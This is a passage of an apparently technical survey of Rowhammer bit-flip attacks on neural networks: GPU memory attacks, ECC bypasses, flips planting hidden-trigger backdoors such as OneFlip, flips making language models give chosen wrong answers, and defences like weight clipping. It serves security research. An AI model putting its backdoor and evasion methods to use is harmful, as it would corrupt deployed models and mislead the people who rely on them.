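Abumandour and colleagues calculated how the two strategies fare in 1 GB of memory with only 0.01 weak cells per million bits. The chance that the memory can flip one particular bit is 0.26%, while the chance that it can flip at least one bit in the wide numbers is between 94.8% and 100%, depending on the network. Progressive bit search needed an average of 28 particular bits on a ResNet-20 in an earlier study, and they put the chance that the memory can flip all 28 at about 10⁻¹¹³. This figure is too low because their formula reserves a separate share of the memory for each bit. Letting every bit use the whole gigabyte would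 raise it to about 10⁻⁷², which makes no practical difference.

They then simulated four densities of weak cells, from 0.01 to 10 per million, and compared CoarseHammer with three earlier attacks that choose specific bits:

- Progressive bit search and a later method called B3FA choose their bits before looking at which cells are weak. Neither brought any network to chance accuracy at any density.
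- The *DeepHammer* search chooses among bits that can flip. At the two lowest densities it landed more flips than CoarseHammer on every network, but it did less damage. At the lowest density it never reached chance.
- CoarseHammer reached chance more often than the other three at every density, and in up to 84% of runs at the lowest one.

The comparison favours CoarseHammer in two ways. First, all four densities lie below the median of the measured DDR4 modules, and the lowest is about a tenth of the smallest measured value, so exact searches would have more cells to choose from on a typical module. Second, an attack counts as successful only if it reduces accuracy to chance. If a 10% relative loss is enough, the *DeepHammer* search does better in 4 of the 24 combinations of network and density.

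On a real Intel machine whose DDR4 memory had built-in protection against Rowhammer, the results were similar but less complete.

| Network | Accuracy before | Median accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet8 | 78.0% | 10.5% |
| ResNet18 | 95.9% | 9.3% |
| ResNet50 | 96.1% | 21.6% |
| MobileNetV1 (two classes) | 85.4% | 52.8% |
| DS-CNN | 92.0% | 9.9% |

Each time the program loaded one of these networks, an average of 2.7 to 11.7 flips landed in the wide numbers. Some flips hit other data, but fewer than 3% of loads ended in a crash. Four large language models also fell to chance accuracy in this test.

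Because the attack doesn't require knowing the weights, it is also harder to evade by changing them. Abumandour and colleagues kept training six networks for 50 rounds while flipping up to four bits in the wide numbers before each round. Training changed up to 40% of the 8-bit weights, which would make a list of target bits chosen beforehand unreliable. On four of the networks, every run still fell to chance accuracy. ResNet18 and ResNet50 recovered somewhat between flips, and 92% and 44% of their runs, respectively, fell to chance.

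The attacker aims these flips at a small part of memory known to be sensitive, but doesn't choose which bits flip within it. This is enough to remove most of a network's tolerance of random errors. Since that part holds less than a tenth of the bits in each of the six networks, it might also be the easiest part to protect. The attack can't reach accelerators that keep these numbers in memory on the processor chip, because Rowhammer affects DRAM.

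### Eight weak cells in a GPU

Graphics processors (GPUs), which run most large networks, have their own memory. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to use Rowhammer to flip bits in the memory of a separate graphics card. They found eight flips in four banks of an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. That is about 0.002 weak cells per million bits, roughly nine thousand times fewer than in the DDR3 module.

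Eight cells would be almost useless against an 8-bit network that needs a dozen chosen flips. Lin and colleagues instead attacked networks with 16-bit floating-point weights, where flipping the top exponent bit can be ruinous. Each weight takes up two bytes, so its top exponent bit is always at the same position in those two bytes. A weak cell at that position can damage whichever weight is stored there.

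Six of the eight cells flipped from 0 to 1, the harmful direction for the top exponent bit. Lin and colleagues tried four of the six on five ImageNet classifiers. Two of the cells lined up with the top exponent bit, and flipping either one reduced average accuracy from 71.3% to 0.1%. The other two lined up with the mantissa, and flipping them changed average accuracy by about 0.02 percentage points. The often-quoted fall from 80% is for ResNet-50, the most accurate of the five.

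For each cell, Lin and colleagues placed the network at 50 random offsets in memory, so that the cell held a different weight each time, and reported the largest loss of accuracy. For one of the two harmful cells, two tries were enough for an average relative loss of 20%, and eight for more than 99%. The attack worked without gradients or a search for sensitive weights because a large share of the weights in a floating-point network are vulnerable, as Hong and colleagues had found in 2019. None of the cells lined up with the top exponent bit of 32-bit weights, so the attack did little damage to networks that use them.

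The attack also required that the attacker share the GPU with the victim and that ECC be off, as it was by default on this card. Lin and colleagues found that turning ECC on would stop the attack, but would take up 6.5% of the memory and slow machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. According to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*, NVIDIA responded by advising customers to enable ECC.

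### More flips, and flips in page tables

Three more GPU attacks had appeared by early April 2026. *GDDRHammer* and *GeForge* came first, followed by *GPUBreach* (2026), which Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) dates to 3 April. Each corrupted either the GPU's page tables, which record where each program's data is stored, or the directory that points to those tables. A corrupted entry can let one program access another's memory.

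This removes the restriction that shaped the attacks on weights. With a few flips in the right records, an attacker can gain free access to the GPU's memory and overwrite as many weights as they like. A flip budget is then a poor guide to the damage. *GDDRHammer* and *GeForge* also took over the computer's main memory when the IOMMU, a protection that limits the GPU's access to that memory, was off. *GPUBreach* took control of the whole machine even with the IOMMU on.

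The first counts of weak cells were small. *GeForge* produced 1,171 flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, and 202 on an A6000, according to Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system*. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, argue that these early counts badly underestimated the problem. They tested four workstation GPUs with ECC off and found 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 for *GPUHammer* and 758 for *GDDRHammer*.

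At these densities, GPU memory resembles the DDR3 module on which Yao and colleagues succeeded. Exact-bit attacks on 8-bit networks may now be practical on such cards, although the *GPUThor* experiments attacked page tables, not weights. The attack produced no flips in the HBM, GDDR6X or newer GDDR6 memory tested. HBM is the stacked memory in many data-centre GPUs, so the evidence does not cover much of the hardware that runs the largest networks.

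### What ECC stops and what gets past it

Lin and colleagues infer that ECC on the A6000 works on 16-byte blocks and corrects one wrong bit in each. This is enough to stop attacks that produce a few scattered flips. OSG (2026), which supports shared computing for research, notes that enabling ECC had prevented both *GPUHammer* and *GPUBreach*.

Lin and colleagues tested four banks on each of the four GPUs with ECC off and recorded about 189,000 flips. With that many flips, some were bound to share a block: 387 blocks had two flips and 2 had three. More than 99% of the flips were alone in their block, so ECC would have corrected them, but a single ECC failure can be enough for an attacker.

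They then switched ECC on for the A6000 and observed 94 errors that it detected but couldn't correct, and one that went through silently. These failures have different consequences:

- **Two flips in a block.** ECC notices the problem and the GPU stops all its programs until someone resets it. This happened about once an hour on average. Recovery can take around 20 minutes on a cloud machine, so an attacker could keep the GPU unavailable for more than a fifth of the time.
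- **Three flips in a block.** In the one case they found, ECC mistook the damage for a single error and "corrected" a fourth bit that had been fine. The program carried on with wrong data.

Programs can also use the corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds after ECC detects the error, because the GPU doesn't stop at once. Lin and colleagues used both this delay and the silent error to take control of the machine with ECC on. Finding suitable cells beforehand took about four days. Their method for detected errors needed the IOMMU off, while the silent error worked with it on.

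For weights alone, ECC remains a strong defence. Ten milliseconds is too short to degrade a service for long, and the only lasting change in four banks was one silent error at a location the attacker didn't choose. That error could still harm a 16-bit floating-point network if it hit an exponent bit, but a quantized network would probably tolerate it unless it fell among the network's wide numbers. The larger danger is an indirect attack through page tables.

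The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* dates NVIDIA's security notice on the attack to 21 August 2026 and reports that the attack works with ECC on all four cards. Lin and colleagues demonstrated this only on the A6000. They rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that doesn't let customers enable ECC. They estimated from the flips without ECC that an A5000 would have an uncorrectable error every 20 minutes.

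Researchers had already used Rowhammer to get past ECC on DDR3 and DDR4 server memory, and they have also got past the error correction built into DDR5 chips. An attacker can look for blocks where several weak cells lie close together.

### Natural errors and the 1% rate

Errors from radiation and worn cells are much rarer than the 1% rates that tolerance research uses. At the highest rate published from 2007 to 2009, one flip per gigabyte per hour, it would take roughly 10,000 years for 1% of the bits in a gigabyte to flip if nobody reloaded the data. Those measurements are old, so they give only a rough idea of modern memory, and newer types such as HBM2e and GDDR7 correct single flips inside the chip.

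The table compares the densities. The Rowhammer rows count weak cells, so they give the error rate an attacker would cause by triggering every one of them.

| Source of errors | Bits affected per million |
|---|---|
| Tolerance research at p = 1% | 10,000 |
| Weakest of 40 DDR4 modules | 2,065 |
| Median of 40 DDR4 modules | 33 |
| *GPUThor*, four GPUs | 8 to 44 |
| DDR3 module in *DeepHammer* | 17 |
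| *GPUHammer*, A6000 | 0.002 |
| Natural errors in one week, highest measured rate | 0.02 |

A blind Rowhammer attacker on the median module would cause an error rate of about 0.003%. An 8-bit network that tolerates 1% random errors in its weights should easily survive that, since the rate is some 300 times lower. Yet Yao and colleagues ruined networks with at most 24 flips on a module with fewer weak cells. The tolerance figures are correct for random errors, but even higher ones would be little evidence that a network can withstand an attacker who chooses which of the same cells to flip.

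Rare natural flips can matter for floating-point networks. VGG16 takes up about half a gigabyte in 32-bit format, so at the highest measured rate it would have a flip about every two hours. About one in 76 random flips does serious damage, so a harmful flip would occur about every six days. At the lowest measured rate, that interval is about 150,000 years. ECC removes almost all of this risk.

NVIDIA's replacement policy also suggests that uncorrectable errors are rare in healthy cards. The company treats a GPU as defective after nine such errors in one bank or 512 in the whole memory. In the *GPUThor* experiments, the A6000 passed the per-bank limit within 18 hours.

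### Guarding more than the weights

If ECC is off or fails, software can check whether the network has changed. Many of these checks assume that an attack will behave like a typical gradient-based one. HASHTAG computes checksums for the layers a gradient search would probably attack. RADAR protects the top bits of 8-bit weights because searches nearly always choose those. NeuroPots adds decoy weights that attract the search and monitors them for changes.

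Abumandour and colleagues argue from how the three defences work, without testing them, that their attack avoids them all because it damages the biases and other wide numbers and uses no gradients. They did test two other defences. Ranger, which forces values back into their normal range, left the attack's success rate unchanged on all six networks. An 8-bit network already clips its values to nearly the same limits, and a damaged bias pushes a whole group of outputs to one of those limits and keeps it there.

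The second, DeepDyve, runs a smaller network alongside the main one and repeats the calculation whenever the two disagree. When Abumandour and colleagues made 20 flips in each network, DeepDyve flagged more than 96% of the inputs. Repeating the calculation didn't help, because the main network's parameters were still corrupted. A system that detected this pattern would need to load a clean copy of them.

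Even a perfect check of every weight and bias would not detect damage to the program that uses them. Developers often run a network in a framework such as PyTorch, but they can also compile it into a standalone program, which contains the network's structure as machine instructions in memory that Rowhammer can reach. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied 16 such programs in *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits*. They made the programs from three large networks and three datasets with two widely used compilers, TVM and Glow.

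A flipped bit in an instruction, unlike one in a weight, can change the calculation itself for every input, for instance by making the program read the wrong data or take the wrong branch. Quantization limits how much a flip can change a weight, but that limit doesn't apply to instructions. Chen and colleagues found an average of 16,599 vulnerable bits per program, and quantized networks were no safer than floating-point ones. On real DDR4 memory, their attacks needed 1.4 flips on average to reduce accuracy to chance. About 71% succeeded with a single flip, and 96% with three or fewer.

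The attacker again needs the network's structure but not its weights. Many vulnerable bits are the same in programs that share a structure and differ only in their weights, so the attacker can compile similar networks and look for bits that ruin all of them. About 70% of the bits selected this way were vulnerable in the actual target, compared with 2% for a baseline method.

Defences for weights do not protect compiled code, as Chen and colleagues emphasise, and checking only the code would leave the weights and biases exposed. Similar attacks can also hit code that a framework shares with other programs, as FrameFlip does by flipping bits in a library for matrix calculations. A more general defence keeps different programs' data physically apart in memory, so that one program's accesses cannot disturb another's data. Citadel, one such system, uses about 7% more memory on average. Abumandour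 and colleagues expect this kind of isolation to stop any Rowhammer attack between programs, whether it aims at weights, biases or code.

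## From 2020: flips that plant a hidden trigger

Most of the attacks described so far make a network fail on nearly every input, which users would soon notice. Other targeted flips leave ordinary accuracy almost intact and change the output only for inputs that contain a trigger, such as a small patch of unusual pixels. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, or sometimes a Trojan. Early backdoors came from tampering with training, for instance by adding doctored examples to the data. Since 2019, researchers have also planted them by flipping bits in a trained network after it is loaded into memory.

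### Two goals at once

An attacker who plants a backdoor wants the network to keep its usual answers on clean inputs and to answer with one chosen class, c, whenever the trigger is present. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, combine both goals in one objective. In the notation of the 2019 search, the attacker looks for flips and a trigger that

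minimise (1 − α) · L(f(x; B̂), t) + α · L(f(x + trigger; B̂), c), with at most N_b bits different between B̂ and B.

The first term is the loss on clean images, with t as the correct answers. The second is the loss on the same images with the trigger added, computed as if c were correct for all of them. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms. Tol and colleagues used 0.5.

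Progressive bit search only has to raise the loss, and many different sets of flips do that. A backdoor is harder to plant because the flips must produce the attacker's chosen answer when the trigger is present and leave the answers on ordinary inputs mostly unchanged. A flip that helps with one of these goals can easily hurt the other. Suppose a flip raises one of the last-layer weights for "dog" by 0.5. If the neuron this weight multiplies has a value of 0.1 on an ordinary picture, the "dog" score rises by 0.05, which rarely changes the answer. If a trigger drives the neuron to 10, the score rises by 5. The trigger also raises the scores of other classes that use this neuron, so the attack works only if the weight for "dog" is now clearly larger than theirs.

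The flips and the trigger therefore have to match. The flip has no effect on a trigger that activates a different neuron, and if the chosen neuron is often active on ordinary pictures, the network would classify those as "dog" too. Random errors come without a matching trigger, and at the rates that tolerance research uses, they also change thousands of unrelated weights.

The version of the 2020 class-targeted attack that tries to spare other images has a similar two-part objective, but it selects inputs by class instead of by a trigger. Its damage was easy to notice, since the flips that Rakin and colleagues used to make the network classify hens as geese also lowered accuracy on everything else by about ten percentage points.

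### Targeted Bit Trojan

*TBT* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) described the first backdoor attack that works by flipping bits in a deployed network. The attacker knows all the weights and has a small sample of images (128 for CIFAR-10), but no training data. The method finds the neurons that matter most to the target class in the last layer and computes an image patch that drives them to high values. It then retrains only the weights that connect those neurons to the target class, aiming to make the network assign images with the patch to that class while still classifying clean images correctly. The attacker flips the bits that differ between the old and new weights.

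The table gives results on CIFAR-10 for an 8-bit ResNet-18 that has 88 million weight bits and was 91.9% accurate before the attack. Attack success is the share of test images that the network assigns to the target class when they carry the trigger.

| Weights changed | Bits flipped | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37 | 79.5% | 79.7% |
| 24 | 84 | 82.3% | 91.9% |
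| 97 | 413 | 89.1% | 93.2% |
| 188 | 803 | 89.2% | 95.6% |

The attack reported in the paper's abstract, with 84 flips and 92% success, lowers accuracy by almost ten points. Keeping the loss below three points took about five times as many flips.

Each changed weight needed about four flips among its eight bits, and two unrelated 8-bit patterns differ by the same number on average. The retraining therefore seems to move each weight to a particular new value without regard to how many flips that takes. Attacks meant only to cause damage mostly flip a single top bit per weight.

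The backdoor was much better hidden in some tests than in others. A trigger covering 6% of the image cut accuracy to 77%, while one covering 12% left it at 91% with about as many flips. Some target classes were much harder to attack than others, although moving the trigger to another corner often helped. On a dataset of house numbers, accuracy dropped from 99.6% to 73.9%, and only 73.8% of triggered images were classified as the target class. On ImageNet, the attack succeeded on 99.98% of triggered images and left accuracy at 69.1%, about normal for an 8-bit ResNet-18.

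### Cutting the number of flips

ProFlip, an attack from 2021, needed far fewer flips. According to *Aegis* (2023), Targeted Bit Trojan changes only the last layer, while ProFlip can choose weights in any layer and searches for the bits that matter most. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, ProFlip reported 97.9% success with 12 flips, and accuracy fell from 93.1% to 90.3%.

*Hardly Perceptible Trojan Attack against Neural Networks with Bit Flips* (2022) reported 98.7% success with 10 flips and no loss of accuracy, using a trigger that people can barely see. Its ResNet-18 had 94.8% accuracy before the attack, so the two attacks were not tested on the same network. On ImageNet, the attack needed 14 flips and lowered accuracy from 69.5% to 65.2%.

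The limited-bit attack of 2021 targets a single chosen image and uses no trigger. *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* argues that this is stealthier because the image is unchanged, whereas people and automatic filters can often spot a trigger. Bai and colleagues later extended the same optimisation to images that carry a trigger.

### Flips that real memory could not supply

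These backdoor designs did not account for how few cells in real memory can flip. In the 128 MB region that Tol and colleagues tested, only 0.036% of the cells flipped. The average number of vulnerable cells per 4 KB page also varied by chip, from about 1 to 109 across 20 DDR3 and DDR4 chips.

They then calculated the chance that the region contains a page with weak cells at exactly the positions an attacker needs. Assuming 34 weak cells per page, the chance is nearly 100% for one position, 3% for two and 0.003% for three. These figures overstate the attacker's chances, because 0.036% of a page is only about 12 cells, not 34.

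This limit severely weakens Targeted Bit Trojan. In the CIFAR-10 ResNets that Tol and colleagues tested, the whole last layer fits into one page, so an attacker can make only one of the planned flips. Their method spreads the flips over all layers, with at most one per page and one per weight, and adjusts the trigger at the same time. The table compares the two methods on 8-bit networks. "Planned" means that every chosen bit flips.

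| Network (accuracy before) | Method | Planned flips | Planned success | Flips memory could deliver | Accuracy after | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 (91.8%) | Targeted Bit Trojan | 44 | 95.4% | 1 | 91.7% | 4.7% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 (91.8%) | Tol and colleagues | 10 | 94.6% | 10 | 89.0% | 92.7% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 (93.1%) | Targeted Bit Trojan | 95 | 88.8% | 1 | 92.6% | 48.1% |
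| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 (93.1%) | Tol and colleagues | 99 | 95.3% | 99 | 90.7% | 93.3% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet (76.1%) | Targeted Bit Trojan | 543 | 99.98% | 1 | 73.8% | 0.1% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet (76.1%) | Tol and colleagues | 1,475 | 98.2% | 1,475 | 68.9% | 96.2% |

The number of flips is a poor guide to how feasible a backdoor is. An attacker could produce 99 flips in memory if they were spread over 99 pages, but not 44 flips in one page. On ImageNet, however, the method restricted to feasible flips needed more than a thousand of them and lowered accuracy by seven points, a drop that a routine test would easily detect.

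Hammering also flipped about four unintended bits in each targeted page. Tol and colleagues say these flips have very little effect on quantized weights. But on ResNet-20, accuracy and attack success rate both ended about two percentage points below the planned values, most likely because of the unintended flips.

### One flip

Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) claim in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* that a single bit flip is enough to plant a hidden trigger. Their attack, OneFlip, works on networks with 32-bit floating-point weights. The attacker needs to know the network's structure and all its weights, have a small set of ordinary images (1,024 in the experiments), and run a program on the same machine, but doesn't need the training data.

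Flipping a weight's top exponent bit would ruin the network, and flipping a mantissa bit would change the weight too little. OneFlip therefore flips a lower exponent bit, which can raise a small positive weight to between 1 and 2. This makes it larger than nearly all the other weights, but not large enough to affect how the network classifies ordinary images. In a test on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, Li and colleagues could set many last-layer weights, one at a time, as high as 30 with little loss of accuracy.

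Earlier methods mostly started with a trigger and then looked for bits to match it. OneFlip first finds a weight that a single bit flip can usefully change, then computes a trigger that strongly activates the neuron feeding that weight.

| Network | Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy lost (points) | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 87.45% | 0.01 | 99.96% |
| VGG-16 | German traffic signs | 90.85% | 0.16 | 99.35% |
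| PreAct-ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 74.96% | 0.05 | 99.93% |
| ViT-B-16, a vision transformer | ImageNet | 81.07% | 0.003 | 99.33% |

These averages cover only pairs of weight and trigger that had already passed a check on the attacker's own images, with at most 0.1% accuracy lost and 100% success. That is fair, since a real attacker would also pick the best pairs, but the averages may not hold for every weight that looks suitable. The comparison with older attacks is less fair. Li and colleagues adapted Targeted Bit Trojan from 8-bit to 32-bit weights, where it needed over 2,000 flips, so the contrast with one flip is weak evidence of how it performs on the 8-bit weights it was designed for.

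The restriction to floating-point weights may not matter much. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (Li et al., 2025) reports that one flip also suffices in quantized networks, with an average success rate of 98.9% and no average loss of accuracy. Earlier results from Tol and colleagues make this more plausible. When only one of Targeted Bit Trojan's flips was left, it still sent 48% of triggered images to the target class on ResNet-18. The figure was under 5% on ResNet-20, so one flip taken from a larger set isn't enough in general, and the trigger has to match that particular flip.

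With so few flips, the attack's success depends mostly on the trigger, and a strong enough pattern can cause misclassification even in an unmodified network. Success rates are therefore most informative when compared with the rate for the same trigger before the flip. The 4.7% for ResNet-20 suggests that the trigger alone had almost no effect there.

OneFlip is much easier to carry out in real memory because it needs only one flip, and having several possible target bits helps as well. Li and colleagues found 11,660 cells on two machines that flip from 0 to 1, the direction OneFlip needs. If each machine had half of these cells, spread at random over the 32,768 bit positions of a page, a given target bit would have a matching cell about 16% of the time. With ten interchangeable targets at different positions, at least one would have a match about 83% of the time.

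Even so, weak cells vary from device to device, and *ROBBIN* (2026) points out that this makes it hard to guarantee that the flips a backdoor needs will be possible on a given machine. *BridgeHammer* (2026) deals with machines whose built-in graphics unit shares main memory with the processor. Its attacker matches the network's pages that need flips with weak places in memory, and the remaining pages with places that do not flip, to preserve accuracy on clean inputs. The placement of those remaining pages matters much less to an attacker who only wants to wreck a network.

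### Changing a language model's answers

Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026), in *TFL*, applied the idea to large language models without a trigger in the usual sense. They looked for flips that make a model give specified wrong answers to two questions, about the first president of the United States and the highest mountain in the world, while still answering other questions properly. They used Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, each in an 8-bit and a 16-bit floating-point version.

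The attack took between 3 and 14 flips, and the number depended strongly on which wrong answer the attacker wanted. On the 16-bit Qwen3-8B, a single flip made the model name William Henry Harrison, a real president, while the unrelated name "Sakiko" took 8 flips. Forcing unrelated answers to both questions took 32 flips and cut the model's score on a reading test to 0.52, compared with 0.76 for plausible wrong answers.

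Guo and colleagues describe the harm to other tasks as slight or almost absent, but their tables give no scores from before the attack. The tables suggest a larger loss on factual questions, because they include results for PrisonBreak, a different attack that makes a model comply with harmful requests. After 50 flips by PrisonBreak, the three 8-bit models scored 61% to 71% on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test. After the new attack they scored 36% to 52%, each 19 to 25 points lower. PrisonBreak is unlikely to have improved the models, so the undamaged models probably scored at least as high as they did after PrisonBreak, unless the evaluations differed in some other way. On mathematics problems and reading, the models scored higher after the new attack than after PrisonBreak in five of six comparisons.

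The evidence covers only two questions, and the attack's selectivity depends on how carefully the search avoids damaging other tasks. When Guo and colleagues removed the search's penalty for harming other tasks and let it flip bits in every layer, the DeepSeek model scored close to zero on two of the three tests and still didn't give the chosen answers after 50 flips. Protecting the last layer, which the main experiments attacked, raised the number of flips needed for the 8-bit Qwen3-8B from 4 to 17 but didn't stop the attack.

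### What accuracy tests and random-error tests can reveal

An accuracy test can expose a backdoor that causes a large drop. The 84-flip version of Targeted Bit Trojan lowers accuracy by nearly ten points, which a test on a few hundred images would reveal. OneFlip lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.01 points, or one image in the 10,000-image test set. On a new test set of that size, measured accuracy would vary by about 0.3 points by chance, so detecting OneFlip's drop would take roughly 44 million new images.

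Random-error tests would also rarely include a flip suitable for a backdoor. The last layer of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 has 5,120 of the network's roughly 11 million weights. Even if each of those 5,120 had a bit that OneFlip could use, only about one random flip in 70,000 would hit such a bit in the 32-bit version. About one random flip in 70 seriously damages floating-point networks of this kind, so there would be about a thousand seriously damaging flips for every one that could support a backdoor.

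Flipping every bit in turn would remove the sampling problem but still miss the backdoor. OneFlip's chosen bits count as harmless under the 10% threshold of the exhaustive 2019 tests, because their effect appears only on images with the matching trigger, which an ordinary test set doesn't contain.

Inspecting the network before deployment doesn't reveal the backdoor, because the attacker flips the bits later. The file on disk stays clean, and Tol and colleagues note that the backdoor disappears when the machine unloads the network from memory. *One-bit Flip is All You Need* (Dong, 2023) assumes an attacker who also takes part in training. The network this attacker releases behaves normally and can escape detection methods, but the attacker can make it malicious with one bit flip on average.

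Comparing the bits in memory with a clean copy would reveal any of these changes if the check covers every weight and runs while the network is in use. The check works even when the defender doesn't know the trigger and the flips don't visibly affect accuracy.

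## From 2020: training for random errors and its effect on targeted flips

Comparing memory with a clean copy detects a flip only after it has happened, but training can reduce the damage that flips do. Stutz and colleagues measured the damage from both random and targeted flips on networks trained in the same ways, so their experiments are the most direct test of whether tolerance of random errors carries over to targeted flips.

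Their main network is the CIFAR-10 classifier with 5.5 million 8-bit weights described earlier, so a bit error rate of p = 1% flips about 440,000 bits. They combined more robust weight quantization, a limit on the size of the weights, and random bit errors injected during training.

### Robust quantization

Stutz and colleagues found that some details left open by the standard recipe for quantization barely affect accuracy but greatly affect how well a network tolerates bit errors. The table gives the average test error over 50 random patterns of bit flips. Each row after the second adds one change to the row above.

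| 8-bit quantization scheme | No flips | p = 0.05% | p = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One range for the whole network | 4.63% | 86.01% | 90.71% |
| A separate range for each layer | 4.36% | 5.51% | 24.76% |
| Range fitted to the layer's smallest and largest weights | 4.36% | 6.47% | 40.78% |
| Unsigned integers | 4.42% | 6.97% | 17.00% |
| Rounding to the nearest integer | 4.32% | 5.10% | 11.28% |

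Flipping the top bit of a weight changes it by about half of the quantization range. If the whole network shares one range, that range must fit the network's largest weight, so a flip in a layer of small weights can make one of them far larger than the others. Giving each layer its own range removes most of that damage.

A fitted range made the network less tolerant, although it should have helped further. If a layer's weights run from −0.1 to 0.5, a symmetric range has to cover −0.5 to 0.5, while a fitted one is only 0.6 wide and makes every weight error 40% smaller. Stutz and colleagues blame the signed integers, because the sign bit no longer gives the sign of the weight when the range is off-centre. Switching to unsigned integers did reduce the network's error at p = 0.5% to 17%, but the explanation seems incomplete, since flipping the top bit moves the weight by half the range in either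 format.

The last change concerns fractions. Programs commonly turn a real number into an integer by dropping the fraction, so 84.9 becomes 84. Training can compensate for this, which is why accuracy without flips hardly depends on it, but the extra inaccuracy makes bit errors more harmful. With 4-bit weights, the effect is extreme. At p = 0.05%, a network that dropped fractions had an error of 90%, and one that rounded them had 5.75%. (Both also used the weight limit described next.)

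Robust quantization alone is not enough at higher error rates, since this is the network whose error rose to 32% at p = 1%.

### Weight clipping

Weight clipping keeps every weight between −w_max and w_max throughout training. Shrinking the weights does not by itself make a network more tolerant of bit errors. If every weight became five times smaller, each flip would change its weight by a fifth as much, but the class scores would shrink too, so the flips would have just as large an effect relative to the scores.

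The weight limit helps because it is combined with the usual training loss, which keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in the right answers. High confidence requires large gaps between the class scores. When no single weight can be large, the network can produce those gaps only by using more weights.

Suppose the "dog" score of 5 comes from ten weights of 0.5, each multiplying a neuron with a value of 1. If weights are limited to 0.1, the network needs fifty of them to reach the same score. A top-bit flip changes a weight by about the size of the layer's largest weight, so it changes the score by about 0.5 in the first network and 0.1 in the second. Removing the whole score takes an attacker about ten flips in the first network and fifty in the second. Random flips land all over the layer, including on weights near zero, but each one also changes the score by only a fifth as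 much in the second network. In this example, spreading the decision over more weights helps against both targeted and random flips.

The trained networks are consistent with this explanation. With clipping, fewer weights were zero and more were close to the limit. At p = 1%, the network's average confidence fell from 97.4% to 78.4% without clipping, but only from 95.9% to 94.7% with a limit of 0.05.

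Stutz and colleagues tested the explanation with label smoothing, which trains a network to give the right class a probability of 0.9 instead of 1. Such a network doesn't need large score gaps, so training does less to spread its decision over many weights. If that spreading protects a clipped network, label smoothing should undo much of the protection. With a clipping limit of 0.15, the error at p = 1% was 13.1% without label smoothing and 29.4% with it, nearly as bad as without clipping.

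A tighter weight limit reduces accuracy somewhat. At 0.05, the error without flips rose from 4.3% to 5.4%. At 0.025, the network could no longer make very confident predictions, and this error reached 7.1%. Normal weight sizes differ a lot between layers, so a single limit may constrain only a few layers. Setting a separate limit for each layer gave better results both with and without flips.

### Random bit error training

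In the third measure, the program puts random flips into a copy of the weights at every training step. If w stands for the weights and w̃ for the damaged copy, training looks for weights that

minimise the average of L(f(x; w̃), y) + L(f(x; w), y),

where y is the correct label and each bit of w̃ has flipped with probability p. The program computes gradients for both copies and uses them to update the undamaged weights. Including the undamaged copy keeps the network accurate when there are no errors. The flips start only once the loss has fallen below a set value, because errors from the very beginning can stop the network from learning at all.

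The flips also have to change from step to step. When Stutz and colleagues trained a network on one fixed pattern at p = 2.5%, its error rate was about 7.4% on that pattern and 61.6% on new random patterns. An unclipped version's error rate rose from 7.9% to 14.1% when only the subset of the fixed pattern's flips at p = 1% remained, which corresponds to running the same chip at a higher voltage.

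The table shows what each measure adds for random errors, again averaged over 50 patterns.

| 8-bit CIFAR-10 network | No flips | p = 0.5% | p = 1% | p = 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust quantization only | 4.32% | 11.28% | 32.05% | 68.65% |
| With clipping at 0.1 | 4.82% | 6.95% | 8.93% | 12.22% |
| With clipping at 0.1 and random error training | 4.90% | 6.36% | 7.41% | 8.65% |
| With layer-by-layer clipping and random error training | 4.62% | 5.62% | 6.36% | 7.02% |

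Weight clipping provides most of the robustness to random bit errors, and training with random errors contributes more as the error rate rises. Without clipping, this training tends to produce a few larger weights, which makes it less effective.

The networks also tolerated bit-error patterns measured on real SRAM chips, including one chip whose errors lined up along columns and mostly turned 0s into 1s. A network trained at p = 1.5% had a classification error of 9.0% on that chip at a bit-error rate of about 1.1%, and 9.4% on a more typical chip at about 2.75%. Training with bit errors in the weights did not help when random bit errors hit the input pictures. At p = 0.5%, the classification error was about 22% with or without that training.

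### The same training under targeted flips

For targeted flips, Stutz and colleagues used their own attack instead of progressive bit search. Each run starts from a random set of flips within the budget. The program computes the gradient for the damaged network and moves all the weights a step in the direction that raises the loss. It then keeps only the largest weight changes, as many as the budget allows, and flips only the highest changed bit in each weight. It repeats these steps 100 times.

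Each step of a run takes 0.15 to 0.2 seconds regardless of how many flips the attacker is allowed, while the 2019 search takes 1 to 2 seconds per step. The table gives the worst error over 80 runs. In some runs the attacker aimed for one class, and in others only tried to raise the loss. Some runs were limited to the first or last layer.

| CIFAR-10 network | No flips | 160 flips | 320 flips | 480 flips | 640 flips |
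|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust quantization only | 4.89% | 91.18% | 91.18% | 91.18% | 91.18% |
| With clipping at 0.05 | 5.34% | 20.48% | 60.76% | 79.12% | 83.93% |
| With clipping and random error training (p = 2%) | 5.42% | 14.66% | 33.86% | 54.24% | 80.36% |
| With clipping and adversarial bit error training | 5.54% | 15.20% | 26.22% | 55.06% | 77.43% |

Adversarial bit error training puts targeted flips into the weights during training instead of random ones.

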